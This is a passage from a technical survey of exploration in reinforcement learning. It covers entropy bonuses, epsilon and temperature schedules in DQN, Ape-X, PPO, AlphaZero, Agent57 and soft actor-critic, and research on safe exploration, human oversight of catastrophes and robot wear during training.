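The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. J therefore reaches its maximum, α ln Z, when π equals π*.

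A task with many steps yields to the same argument, starting from the last step and working backwards. The best attainable value of a state is

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average V of the state that follows. The best policy is then exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α), which is again a softmax, except that Q now includes the entropy bonuses the agent expects to collect later.

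So α acts as the temperature here too. As it approaches zero, V approaches the value of the best action and the policy becomes greedy.

Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general result, in which the agent is penalized for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(Q/α). The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy chooses uniformly at random.

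### A harmful action, with and without a penalty

Haarnoja and colleagues count it as an advantage of soft actor-critic that the policy gives equal probability to actions that seem equally attractive. This is only an advantage if the reward covers everything that matters. Suppose the cyclist has two equally fast streets to choose from, and on one of them she always knocks down a pedestrian. The safe street has a reward of 0 and the harmful one a reward of −c, where c is the penalty for the harm. The best policy takes the harmful street with probability

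P(harmful) = e^(−c/α) / (1 + e^(−c/α)) = 1 / (1 + e^(c/α))

The table gives the results for α = 0.2.

| Penalty c | Chance of harm per step | Chance of harm at least once in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 0.055% | 5.4% |
| 1.84 | 0.010% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.0045% | 0.45% |

With a penalty of 1, which is five times α, the cyclist has about a 49% chance of hitting someone within 100 mornings. More training would not reduce this risk, because the formula describes a fully trained policy that accounts for the penalty exactly. The risk remains because the added randomness earns a bonus of 0.0080 per step, which exceeds the average loss of 0.0067 from the penalty.

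To keep the risk under 1%, the penalty has to be about 1.84 for a 100-step task and about 2.76 for a 10,000-step task, so it grows slowly with the length of the task. But it is proportional to α, so doubling α to encourage exploration requires doubling the penalty to keep the same level of safety.

When c is zero, exploration is unpenalised and she takes the harmful street with probability one half at every α above zero. Lowering α does not help, because it magnifies differences in reward and here there are none. If the harmful street is slightly faster and the reward counts travel time, lowering α makes her more likely to take it. With an advantage of a tenth of a minute, she takes it 62% of the time at α = 0.2 and 99.3% of the time at α = 0.02.

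The formula also underestimates the danger early in training. While the cyclist's estimates for the two streets are still equal, she takes the harmful street half the time, no matter how large the true penalty is.

A two-action model with one step is simpler than real tasks, which may offer many harmful actions and few safe ones. With nine harmful streets instead of one, each with a penalty of 1, the chance of harm at α = 0.2 rises from 0.67% to 5.7% per step. A neural network also applies what it learns in one state to others, so the agent may learn from one accident to avoid similar ones, or may learn the wrong lesson.

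The largest omission is what happens after the accident. If an accident prevents the agent from earning later reward, the loss acts as a penalty even if the reward function doesn't include one. Losing entropy bonuses has a similar but weak effect. Suppose a robot has 100 steps, all with zero reward, and on each it can either carry on or do something that breaks it and ends the rollout. On the first step, the best policy breaks the robot with probability 1/101 rather than 1/2, because a broken robot collects no more bonuses. But there are 101 possible rollouts, one for each step on which the robot could break and one in which it survives. All have the same reward, so the policy makes them equally likely, and the robot survives with probability only 1/101. The cyclist has no such protection, since she may lose nothing by knocking down a pedestrian.

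### Better exploration or easier optimisation?

Entropy bonuses are usually said to work because they make the agent try more things, and 2017 experiments by Haarnoja and colleagues support this explanation. In one, a simulated swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction, with a large extra reward beyond a finish line on one side. All the maximum-entropy runs ended up swimming that way. With DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and adds noise for exploration, 20% of runs settled on the wrong direction. In another, a four-legged robot had to choose between two passages in a maze, one of them blocked further on. Every maximum-entropy run found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs. The bonus may not fully explain these results, because the maximum-entropy policy could also favour several quite different actions at once, which DDPG's could not.

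Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested whether an entropy bonus helps only by bringing in more varied data. They used a 5 by 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another, and removed the need to explore by calculating the gradient exactly. A bonus that helped only by varying the data should have made no difference here. Without a bonus, about 25% of random starting points led to the poorer reward, while none did with a bonus that shrank during training.

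Their explanation is based on the shape of the objective. If each policy is a point on a map and its average reward is the height, training moves uphill. In the grid, the policies that head for the two corners lie on flat ground with a deep valley between them, so a learner at the poorer one has no upward slope to follow. Adding entropy tilts the flat ground and opens a path across the valley.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated walking robots, setting the amount of noise in the actions directly instead of through a bonus. For two of the robots, Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate was ten times larger with the most noise than with the least. Policies trained with more noise also ended with two to eight times the reward when tested without noise. For a third robot, HalfCheetah, noise made little difference to the final result. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because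 each setting had only five runs, but the contrast between the robots suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus can speed up learning even with exact gradients. Without a bonus, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and this method cannot achieve a better rate. With a fixed bonus, the objective becomes reward plus bonus, and the gap to its best value shrinks in proportion to e^(−Ct), where C is a constant. Reducing the gap tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many updates without the bonus, but only a fixed number of extra updates with it. That number can be large, since C depends on how rare the policy's rarest action becomes.

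The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate score for every action in every state, which no large neural network does. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extended the fast rate to some policies with continuous states and actions.

The entropy bonus speeds up training, but it also changes the policy that training converges to. In the three-action example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the best policy under a bonus with α = 0.1 takes the best action only 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. Its average reward is 0.973, and further training with the same bonus will not raise it to 1.

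Mei and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to train with the bonus until the best action is also the most likely, then switch it off. Their formula for this first phase depends on the gap between the two best actions, which the agent does not know, and the phase may have to be very long when α is small because its length grows with e^(1/α). The second is to lower α gradually, in proportion to 1/ln t, much like the softmax schedule that Singh and colleagues proposed for action values. They could prove only partial results for this second remedy.

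An entropy bonus can improve both the data and the optimisation, and the two effects are hard to separate outside small grids. The results with exact gradients mean that a higher score after adding a bonus is not, by itself, evidence of better exploration.

### Randomness without information

Mei and colleagues also doubt that the bonus solves the exploration problem, because it does not account for what the agent does not know. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) develop this objection in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* with a problem in which the agent knows the reward for every action except the second. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. All the others give slightly less than 1.

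If the agent has more than a few attempts left, it should try the second action immediately. A bad result gives 3 less reward than the first action would, while a good one lets the agent get 1 more on every later attempt. A softmax policy uses only the average values, which are 0 for the second action and about 1 for the others. With 100 actions and α = 0.2, it tries the second action about once in 14,700 attempts. Raising α to 1 increases this to once in 270. Even completely random choice would try it only once in 100 attempts, and would waste most of the others.

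O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the average regret of several methods. The best possible method has a regret of 1.5, and Thompson sampling has 2. The regret of soft Q-learning, the maximum-entropy method, grows with the number of actions even at the most favourable α. They found the same weakness on DeepSea, a grid version of the corridor in which the agent reaches the reward only by moving right at every step. Thompson sampling worked on large grids but soft Q-learning did not, whether the agent stored its estimates in a table or used a neural network.

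Their fix, K-learning, keeps the softmax rule but adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried and sets the temperature by a schedule. Similarly, the agent in *EUBRL* (2025) gives more weight to uncertainty where it has learned little and more to reward where it has learned a lot. Both methods direct trials to actions the agent can still learn from. Like UCB1, they are not necessarily safer. In the problem with one unknown, they favour the second action despite its 50% chance of being the harmful one.

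### The case for keeping the bonus

O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that maximum-entropy methods are easy to implement, work with neural networks and can do extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) repeats both the objection and the concession. An entropy bonus needs only the probabilities the policy already produces, whereas a directed method needs an estimate of how much the agent doesn't know, which is hard to get from a large network.

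Supporters also argue that an entropy bonus makes policies robust, because a policy that has learned several ways to do a task can still succeed when one stops working. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained without a bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy often got round it. When the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, both policies succeeded if the hole moved slightly, but only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. Both failed at larger shifts.

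They also proved that maximum-entropy training guarantees a minimum reward under certain changes to the environment. But to protect a given reward against changes in how the environment behaves, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic version of that reward, which may be hard to calculate. The protection grows with the policy's entropy, and in their experiments only large values of α gave much protection. A similar guarantee covers errors in the reward itself, but only if the true reward is not too far below the one used in training. A serious harm that the reward omits could easily fall outside that limit.

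One of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments suggests that an entropy bonus can be compatible with caution. An agent had to cross an area where some regions carried a large penalty. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic while it passed those regions and became more random afterwards. When the researchers instead added the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy, it could get round a new obstacle only by entering the penalised regions. The maximum-entropy policy was cautious near the penalised regions because the penalty was part of its reward. Without the penalty, the bonus would have encouraged it to enter them.

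## Exploration schedules in deep reinforcement learning, 2013 to 2021

The decay rules from bandit theory use counts of how often the agent has visited each state. An agent that plays a video game from the screen rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so these counts are of little use. Researchers who trained neural networks therefore set the amount of randomness in other ways. Some lowered it on a fixed timetable, some ran many copies of the agent with different amounts, and some let a second algorithm adjust it during training.

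### DQN and the falling ε

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play seven Atari games using only the screen images and the score. Their algorithm, the deep Q-network or DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the action values. It outperformed earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The agent chose its actions by epsilon-greedy, with

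ε(t) = max(0.1, 1 − 0.9 · t/1,000,000)

where t is the number of frames so far. The first actions are completely random, ε is 0.55 after half a million frames, and it stays at 0.1 from the millionth frame until training ends at 10 million. Mnih and colleagues used these numbers for all seven games. They wanted the agent to see enough of each game's states, but did not explain why the fall should take a million frames. A high starting value makes sense because an untrained network's favourite action is arbitrary.

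The agent acts at random for about 550,000 frames while ε is falling and for another 900,000 afterwards. Most of its random moves therefore come after the decay has ended, when it may be playing well enough for one bad move to spoil a promising game. The agent stores its latest million frames and learns from random samples of them, so it is still training on some of the early random play until about frame two million.

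Mnih and colleagues changed all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 so that they could use one learning rate for every game. They acknowledged that this kept the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. On the cliff walk, the same change would remove the large penalty that leads SARSA to take the detour.

Later users had to adjust the decay schedule to their own experiments. *MinAtar* (2019), a set of simplified Atari games, uses a decay period one-tenth as long as DQN's because its games take fewer frames to master. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) trains Atari agents for only 100,000 steps and sets the decay period to 5,000. Because the decay period is chosen before training starts, setting it requires a guess about how long learning will take.

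### A different ε for every copy

In the 2016 paper that introduced A3C, Mnih and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents, running 16 copies of each in parallel. Each copy periodically drew one of three schedules, in which ε fell from 1 to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.5 over the first four million frames. The researchers found that giving the copies different exploration policies made training more robust and generally improved results.

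Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, dropped the decay altogether. Their system, Ape-X, runs 360 copies of a DQN-style agent, and copy number i keeps the same value throughout training:

ε_i = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of copies and i runs from 0 to N − 1. The most random copy has an ε of 0.4 and the least random has an ε of 0.00066. The average ε is about 0.06, and roughly two fifths of the copies have an ε below 0.01.

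Horgan and colleagues wanted the low ε values so that some copies would get deep into a game, and the high values to keep the data from becoming too specialised. The least random copy has a 94% chance of making 100 decisions in a row without a random one, compared with about 0.003% for a DQN agent with ε at 0.1. All the copies send their experience to a shared memory, and a single learner trains most often on the parts its network predicted worst.

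Across 57 Atari games, Ape-X reached a median score of 434% of the human level, compared with 223% for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. But Ape-X also used 22.8 billion frames per game, 114 times as many as Rainbow, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the spread of ε values. In a more direct test, replacing the full range with six fixed values gave only slightly worse results overall.

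The amount of fresh data mattered more. Scores rose consistently as the number of copies increased from 8 to 256, even though the learner did not make more updates. Storing every experience from 32 copies eight times did not produce the same gain.

Horgan and colleagues note that the method does not directly suit tasks where data is expensive. When mistakes do damage, the method also keeps causing harm throughout training. On the edge route of the cliff walk, a copy with ε at 0.4 would fall on 69% of its attempts, and training would not lower that rate.

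### Entropy coefficients in A3C and PPO

A3C samples its actions from the policy itself, so it needs no ε. Mnih and colleagues set the entropy coefficient to 0.01 for Atari and a car-racing simulator, and to 0.0001 for simulated robots.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, a policy-gradient method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one round of updates. They used an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 on Atari to ensure sufficient exploration, but no bonus in their main robot tests. For a simulated humanoid that had to run and steer, they reduced the randomness directly by shrinking the standard deviation of its normally distributed actions from 0.50 to 0.20 during training.

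A coefficient of 0.01 is small. In the one-step case, if an action is worth 0.05 less than the best one, the softmax rule with α = 0.01 picks it less than 1% as often. The bonus therefore mainly affects choices between actions that seem almost equally good.

*Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ran PPO on simulated control tasks and found that an entropy coefficient of 0.01 helped in some of them, but at 0.05 and above the entropy grew without bound. This can happen because a bell curve has no maximum entropy. Its entropy rises with the logarithm of its width, so each doubling of the width increases the bonus by the same amount. By contrast, the entropy of a choice among 18 joystick actions can't exceed ln 18.

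*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a PPO agent that adjusted another algorithm's settings while that algorithm ran. Without an exploration bonus, the agent quickly settled on one strategy before it had explored the alternatives, and with a high bonus coefficient it kept fluctuating and never converged.

### AlphaGo Zero's first 30 moves

AlphaGo Zero, the program with which DeepMind mastered Go in 2017 through self-play alone, changes its temperature within each game. Before every move it searches through possible continuations and counts how often the search tried each candidate move. If N(a) is that count, the program plays move a with probability

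p(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

This is the softmax rule with ln N(a) in place of the action value. For the first 30 moves of each game τ is 1, so a move with 500 of 800 visits has a 62.5% chance of being played. After that τ is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move. The random opening gives the program a variety of positions to learn from, and choosing the most visited move afterward makes the result a better indication of who was winning. The rule stays the same throughout training.

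The program also adds noise at the root of the search, the current position. A neural network assigns each move a probability, and the program mixes in random numbers with a weight of 25%. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which extended the method to other games, scales this noise to the number of legal moves in a typical position.

The noise gives every move some chance of being examined further, but the search can still reject a bad move before the program plays it. Trying a rejected move uses only computing time. This safety depends on an exact simulator, which the rules of Go provide but most real tasks lack.

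*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out two drawbacks of AlphaZero's move sampling. The randomness makes the program learn from games between weaker versions of itself, which slows its improvement. The program also explores late positions less because it samples moves only at the start of a game.

### Agent57 and a bandit over settings

Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm to choose among exploration settings. It builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which adds a bonus to its reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 has a family of policies that differ in how much weight they put on this bonus and on distant rewards. Each policy is an arm of the bandit, and the arm's reward is the game score from a rollout with that policy. The algorithm is a form of UCB that uses only recent rollouts, because a policy that helps early in training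 may not help later.

*Agent57* (2020) reports that the best arm changed during training and differed between games. The agent was the first to score above the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, but it also included other changes, such as a new way of representing action values, so its scores can't be attributed to the bandit alone. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent needed several orders of magnitude more interactions with the games than people do.

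### How soft actor-critic tunes α

The effect of α, like that of temperature, depends on the size of the rewards, so a value that suits one task may not suit another. A value can also become unsuitable within one task as the policy improves and collects larger rewards. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) therefore let the user choose a target entropy and had the algorithm find the α that achieves it.

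As a rule of thumb, the target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints to control, has a target of −6. Entropy can be negative because the actions are continuous, so the formula uses probability densities, which can exceed one. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has an entropy of ln w, so a target of −1 per joint is equivalent to choosing uniformly from an interval of width 0.37, or about 18% of the range from −1 to 1.

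The algorithm adjusts α to reduce

J(α) = α · (H − H̄)

where H is the policy's current average entropy and H̄ is the target. The slope with respect to α is H − H̄, so one plain gradient step is

α ← α − λ(H − H̄)

with a learning rate λ of 0.0003. Suppose that α is 0.2 and an untrained HalfCheetah policy chooses evenly over the whole range of each joint. Its entropy is 6 ln 2, or 4.16, which is 10.16 above the target. The step lowers α to 0.2 − 0.0003 × 10.16, or about 0.197. If the entropy later drops to −7, the difference is −1 and α rises by 0.0003. The optimiser that Haarnoja and colleagues used rescales these steps, but they point in the same direction.

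The entropy target applies to the average over states. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected a fixed entropy for every state because the policy should be free to explore where the best action is uncertain and act more predictably where it is clear. In their benchmarks, tuning α automatically worked well on every task and avoided the separate search that a fixed α needed.

Automatic tuning can also cancel out a penalty for harm. If the cyclist has one safe street and one harmful street, and the target entropy is 0.04 nats, she has to take the harmful street about 0.67% of the time to reach the target. With a penalty of 1, α settles at 0.2. Doubling the penalty doubles α, and she takes the harmful street as often as before. In a task with many states, the policy can do better by acting randomly in states where that is harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that safety-critical systems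 may need a more conservative target or a separate safety layer.

### A test with 250,000 agents

Later users got most of these settings from published code, and few people tested them separately. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated walking and running tasks to compare over 50 design choices. They randomly varied related choices together and looked at which values were common among the best agents.

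They found no evidence that an entropy bonus or constraint helped significantly on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, the entropy constraint helped most, but the gain was much the same whatever minimum entropy they set. They concluded that the gain probably came from the constraint's strong initial weight, before the algorithm adjusted it, and so from early in training.

The starting policy had a much clearer effect. The best agents began with actions centred on zero, almost independent of observations, and with a fairly small spread. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy network's last layer, which produces this behaviour, raised performance on the humanoid task by 66% on its own. An initial standard deviation of 0.5 worked best on every task except Hopper, a one-legged robot that did better with a larger one. Actions must lie between −1 and 1, and nearly a third of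 the initial samples would fall outside that range at a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 5% at 0.5.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that careful initialization of the policy already provides enough exploration and makes the entropy bonus redundant. Their results may not carry over to tasks with rare rewards, since all five of their tasks give frequent rewards. Their scoring also puts entropy at a disadvantage, because they tested policies with randomly sampled actions and averaged the scores over all of training.

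The findings are hard to reconcile with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who found that added noise helped a lot on Hopper and Walker but little on HalfCheetah. The two studies used different algorithms and starting policies. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes from this line of work that the value of an entropy bonus depends on the initial policy and on how the task behaves.

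### What each approach takes for granted

| Approach | Example | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decay | DQN | Someone can estimate how long exploration needs to last | Randomness falls before the agent finds a reward, or lasts longer than necessary |
| Spread of values | Ape-X | Data is cheap and mistakes do no lasting damage | The most random copies keep making the same mistakes |
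| Feedback on entropy | Soft actor-critic | Someone can choose a suitable average entropy | The policy meets the target but learns nothing useful, or does harm |
| Feedback on reward | Agent57 | Scores reveal which setting is best, and there are enough rollouts to compare them | The bandit has little to go on when rewards are rare or rollouts are expensive |

A fixed decay schedule fails badly when it ends before the agent has found any reward. It lowers ε even though the agent's estimates are all still zero and give it nothing to exploit. In the 20-square corridor, with ties broken as before, the chance of success in one rollout falls from one in a million at ε = 1 to one in 19 million at 0.5 and one in 17 trillion at 0.1. Once ε is that low, even a very long training run is unlikely to find the reward.

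A spread of values avoids this problem because some copies remain fairly random. The most random Ape-X copy would have a chance of about one in 91 million per rollout, which is lower than DQN's at the start of training but far higher than DQN's after the decay.

Results on *Montezuma's Revenge* show that the exploration schedule is only part of the problem. The first reward in the game is a key worth 100 points. In results Mnih and colleagues collected in 2016, DQN averaged 50 points and the best version of A3C averaged 67, so many of their games ended without the key. Schulman and colleagues reported 42 for PPO, which used a constant entropy coefficient and no decaying ε. PPO and the two algorithms they compared it with all scored zero on another game, *Venture*.

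Feedback on entropy can fail in a similar way. While there is no reward, the entropy bonus keeps soft actor-critic's policy close to uniform, so its entropy stays above the target. The algorithm responds by lowering the temperature α until small errors in the estimated action values are enough to make the policy more predictable. The policy can therefore lose much of its randomness before the agent has found any reward.

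Some later versions also lower the target during training. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) does this for tasks with a fixed list of actions. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), the target for a game with 18 actions falls from about 13 effective options to 1.3. The algorithm still adjusts α by feedback, but whoever sets the target's schedule must again guess how long the agent will need to explore.

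## Damage during learning becomes a research problem, 2012 to 2020

Most exploration schedules are most random at the start of training, when the agent has learned least about what its actions do. In a video game this wastes only computing time, but a robot trained this way can break itself or hurt someone in its first few minutes. In the 2010s, a growing number of researchers asked how an agent could explore without causing such harm.

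### Why the start of training is the most dangerous

An agent that starts with no knowledge acts almost at random, either because its schedule sets ε close to 1 or because its value estimates are still equal, which makes softmax choice uniform at any temperature. If one action in four is harmful, such an agent has a 6% chance of getting through ten steps without taking it.

A large penalty in the reward can make an agent less likely to repeat a catastrophic action, but it can't prevent the first one, because the agent receives the penalty only after the harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Trial without Error* (2017) that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings avoids a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action or a similar one. Neural networks also learn in small steps, so one accident is often not enough to teach the agent to avoid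 another.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small grid in which a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. If the robot steps into the water, it breaks and the rollout ends. At every step the robot receives its distance from the nearest water, and the aim is to keep that distance above zero throughout training. Two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, were each trained for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to use the distance as a constraint, so both ignored it.

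A rollout lasts at most 100 steps, so each agent had at least 10,000 attempts. A hundred failures in that many attempts would be a good record in simulation but would wreck a hundred real robots.

### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Much of the theory of exploration ignores the possibility that a robot will be wrecked while it learns. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) traced this to the assumption that the environment is ergodic, which many authors treat as a harmless technicality. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so that it can eventually recover from every mistake. The cliff walk is ergodic because a fall only sends the agent back to the start, but a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it took off. Standard guarantees for methods that send the agent to the states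 it has visited least hold only in ergodic environments, and Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before such a method had explored very much.

They replaced the assumption with a requirement. The user chooses a safety level δ, and an exploration policy is acceptable only if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to its starting state after a recall) ≥ δ

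The recall can come at any time, and the probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The agent must choose one return policy in advance, so a trip may still be unsafe if the agent knows that a way back exists but not whether it is to the left or the right. Checking the requirement exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that is easier to check.

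They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real height data for an area of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could drive into a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
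| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. Greater caution still reduced learning. The rover with a safety level of 0.70 learned nearly five times as much as the one at 0.98, and safe exploration was impossible at a level of 1.

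Unlike many agents, the rover had a rough map from satellite measurements and could measure the height of nearby ground before driving onto it. An agent that could learn about a slope only by going down it would have had no way to avoid the craters. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also needs some prior knowledge, because it explores outwards from a set of points known to be safe.

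### Safe exploration as a problem in AI safety

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents. They asked how to ensure that exploratory actions don't have harmful or irreversible consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Their example is an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

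Engineers often prevent such damage by programming safeguards by hand. A helicopter, for example, can have a fixed routine that overrides its policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

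Amodei and colleagues also warned that a better explorer could do more harm. Random actions tend to cancel out, whereas an agent that follows one exploratory plan for a long time can get much further into danger. In the 20-square corridor, for example, an agent that chooses at random almost never reaches the far end, while a directed explorer soon does. If the far end held a hazard instead of a reward, the random agent would be much safer. Their paper gave no experimental evidence for the warning, and it does not apply to every hazard, since a single random step can take an agent over the edge of a cliff.

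### Disasters that agents forget and repeat

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a DQN agent can forget what it learned from an accident and repeat the accident, so the damage can continue beyond the early part of training.

As the policy improves, accidents become rare, and the records of old ones drop out of DQN's store of recent experience. From then on, nothing keeps the estimated value of the dangerous action low. Updates for other states also shift the network's estimates for the state where that action is dangerous, so the policy can drift back until the agent has another accident. Keeping all experience would only slow this down, because accidents would make up an ever smaller share of the data. An agent that stores its estimates in a table does not have this problem, since changing one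 entry leaves the others alone.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to demonstrate the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves a small step left or right each turn. The reward is the player's height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. A good policy is simply to move right below a certain point and left above it. DQN quickly learned to avoid the fall, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell off again. On Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, it settled into failing at a constant rate.

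Their remedy is a second network that estimates F(s), the probability that state s will lead to disaster within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a disaster, and it never discards the dangerous ones. The Q-learning target becomes

r + max_b Q(s′, b) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. With this change, all the agents in the hill game eventually stopped falling. Results on Atari were more mixed. The agents lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* they scored higher while dying about as often as before. The second network also has to learn from real disasters, so it cannot prevent the first few.

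### A human who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent even the first accident by having a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions before they took effect. They chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. When the human blocked an action, a safe one replaced it and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

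Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agents still played well. In *Road Runner*, it cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Some deaths still occurred because the classifier failed to recognise some dangerous situations.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received penalties but were not blocked after the initial period. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling towards zero in any of the three games.

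To find out why, the researchers took an agent that had mastered *Pong* and counted how often it attempted the catastrophe, with learning and random choice each switched on or off.

| Attempted catastrophes per rollout | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Lowering the temperature late in training would therefore not have made this agent safe.

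The main weakness of human oversight is the time it takes:

human time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong* this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The human could finish this quickly because the untrained agent attempted the catastrophe about once every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it did so only about once every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* until it had reached all the ledges it could fall from would take at least a year. Their three games were also favourable cases, because the human could slow them down and avert each catastrophe at the last moment.

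Human attention is still a bottleneck in robot learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing systems generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second learning agent, but a human can still take over if needed.

### Wear on real robots

Exploration can also damage a robot gradually. The usual method in simulation adds new random noise to each motor command at every step. On a real robot this produces rapid, jerky movements. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that these movements can wear out or damage the motors while achieving little exploration, because the robot's body smooths out fast changes and successive pushes cancel. When they tried the method on a robot neck moved by tendons, they had to stop early because the noise was damaging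 the tendons and would have snapped them.

Their alternative makes the noise depend on the robot's state, so that similar states get similar noise, and changes the pattern only every few steps. They measured jerkiness on a scale from 0 to 100 in four simulated tasks. For Hopper, changing the pattern every eight steps instead of adding new noise at each step cut jerkiness from 3.6 to 2.4, and the average score rose from 2,434 to 2,646. For HalfCheetah, jerkiness fell from 4.8 to 4.1, but the score also fell, from 2,994 to 2,850. With the smoother noise, the real neck learned to reach its targets in two hours of training, with average errors below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees.

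Smoother noise protects motors and tendons, but it does not keep a robot away from the edge of a table. It could even take the robot there sooner, because it pushes in one direction for longer. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) adds that a robot can learn a gait so jerky or wasteful of energy that it damages the robot or its surroundings.

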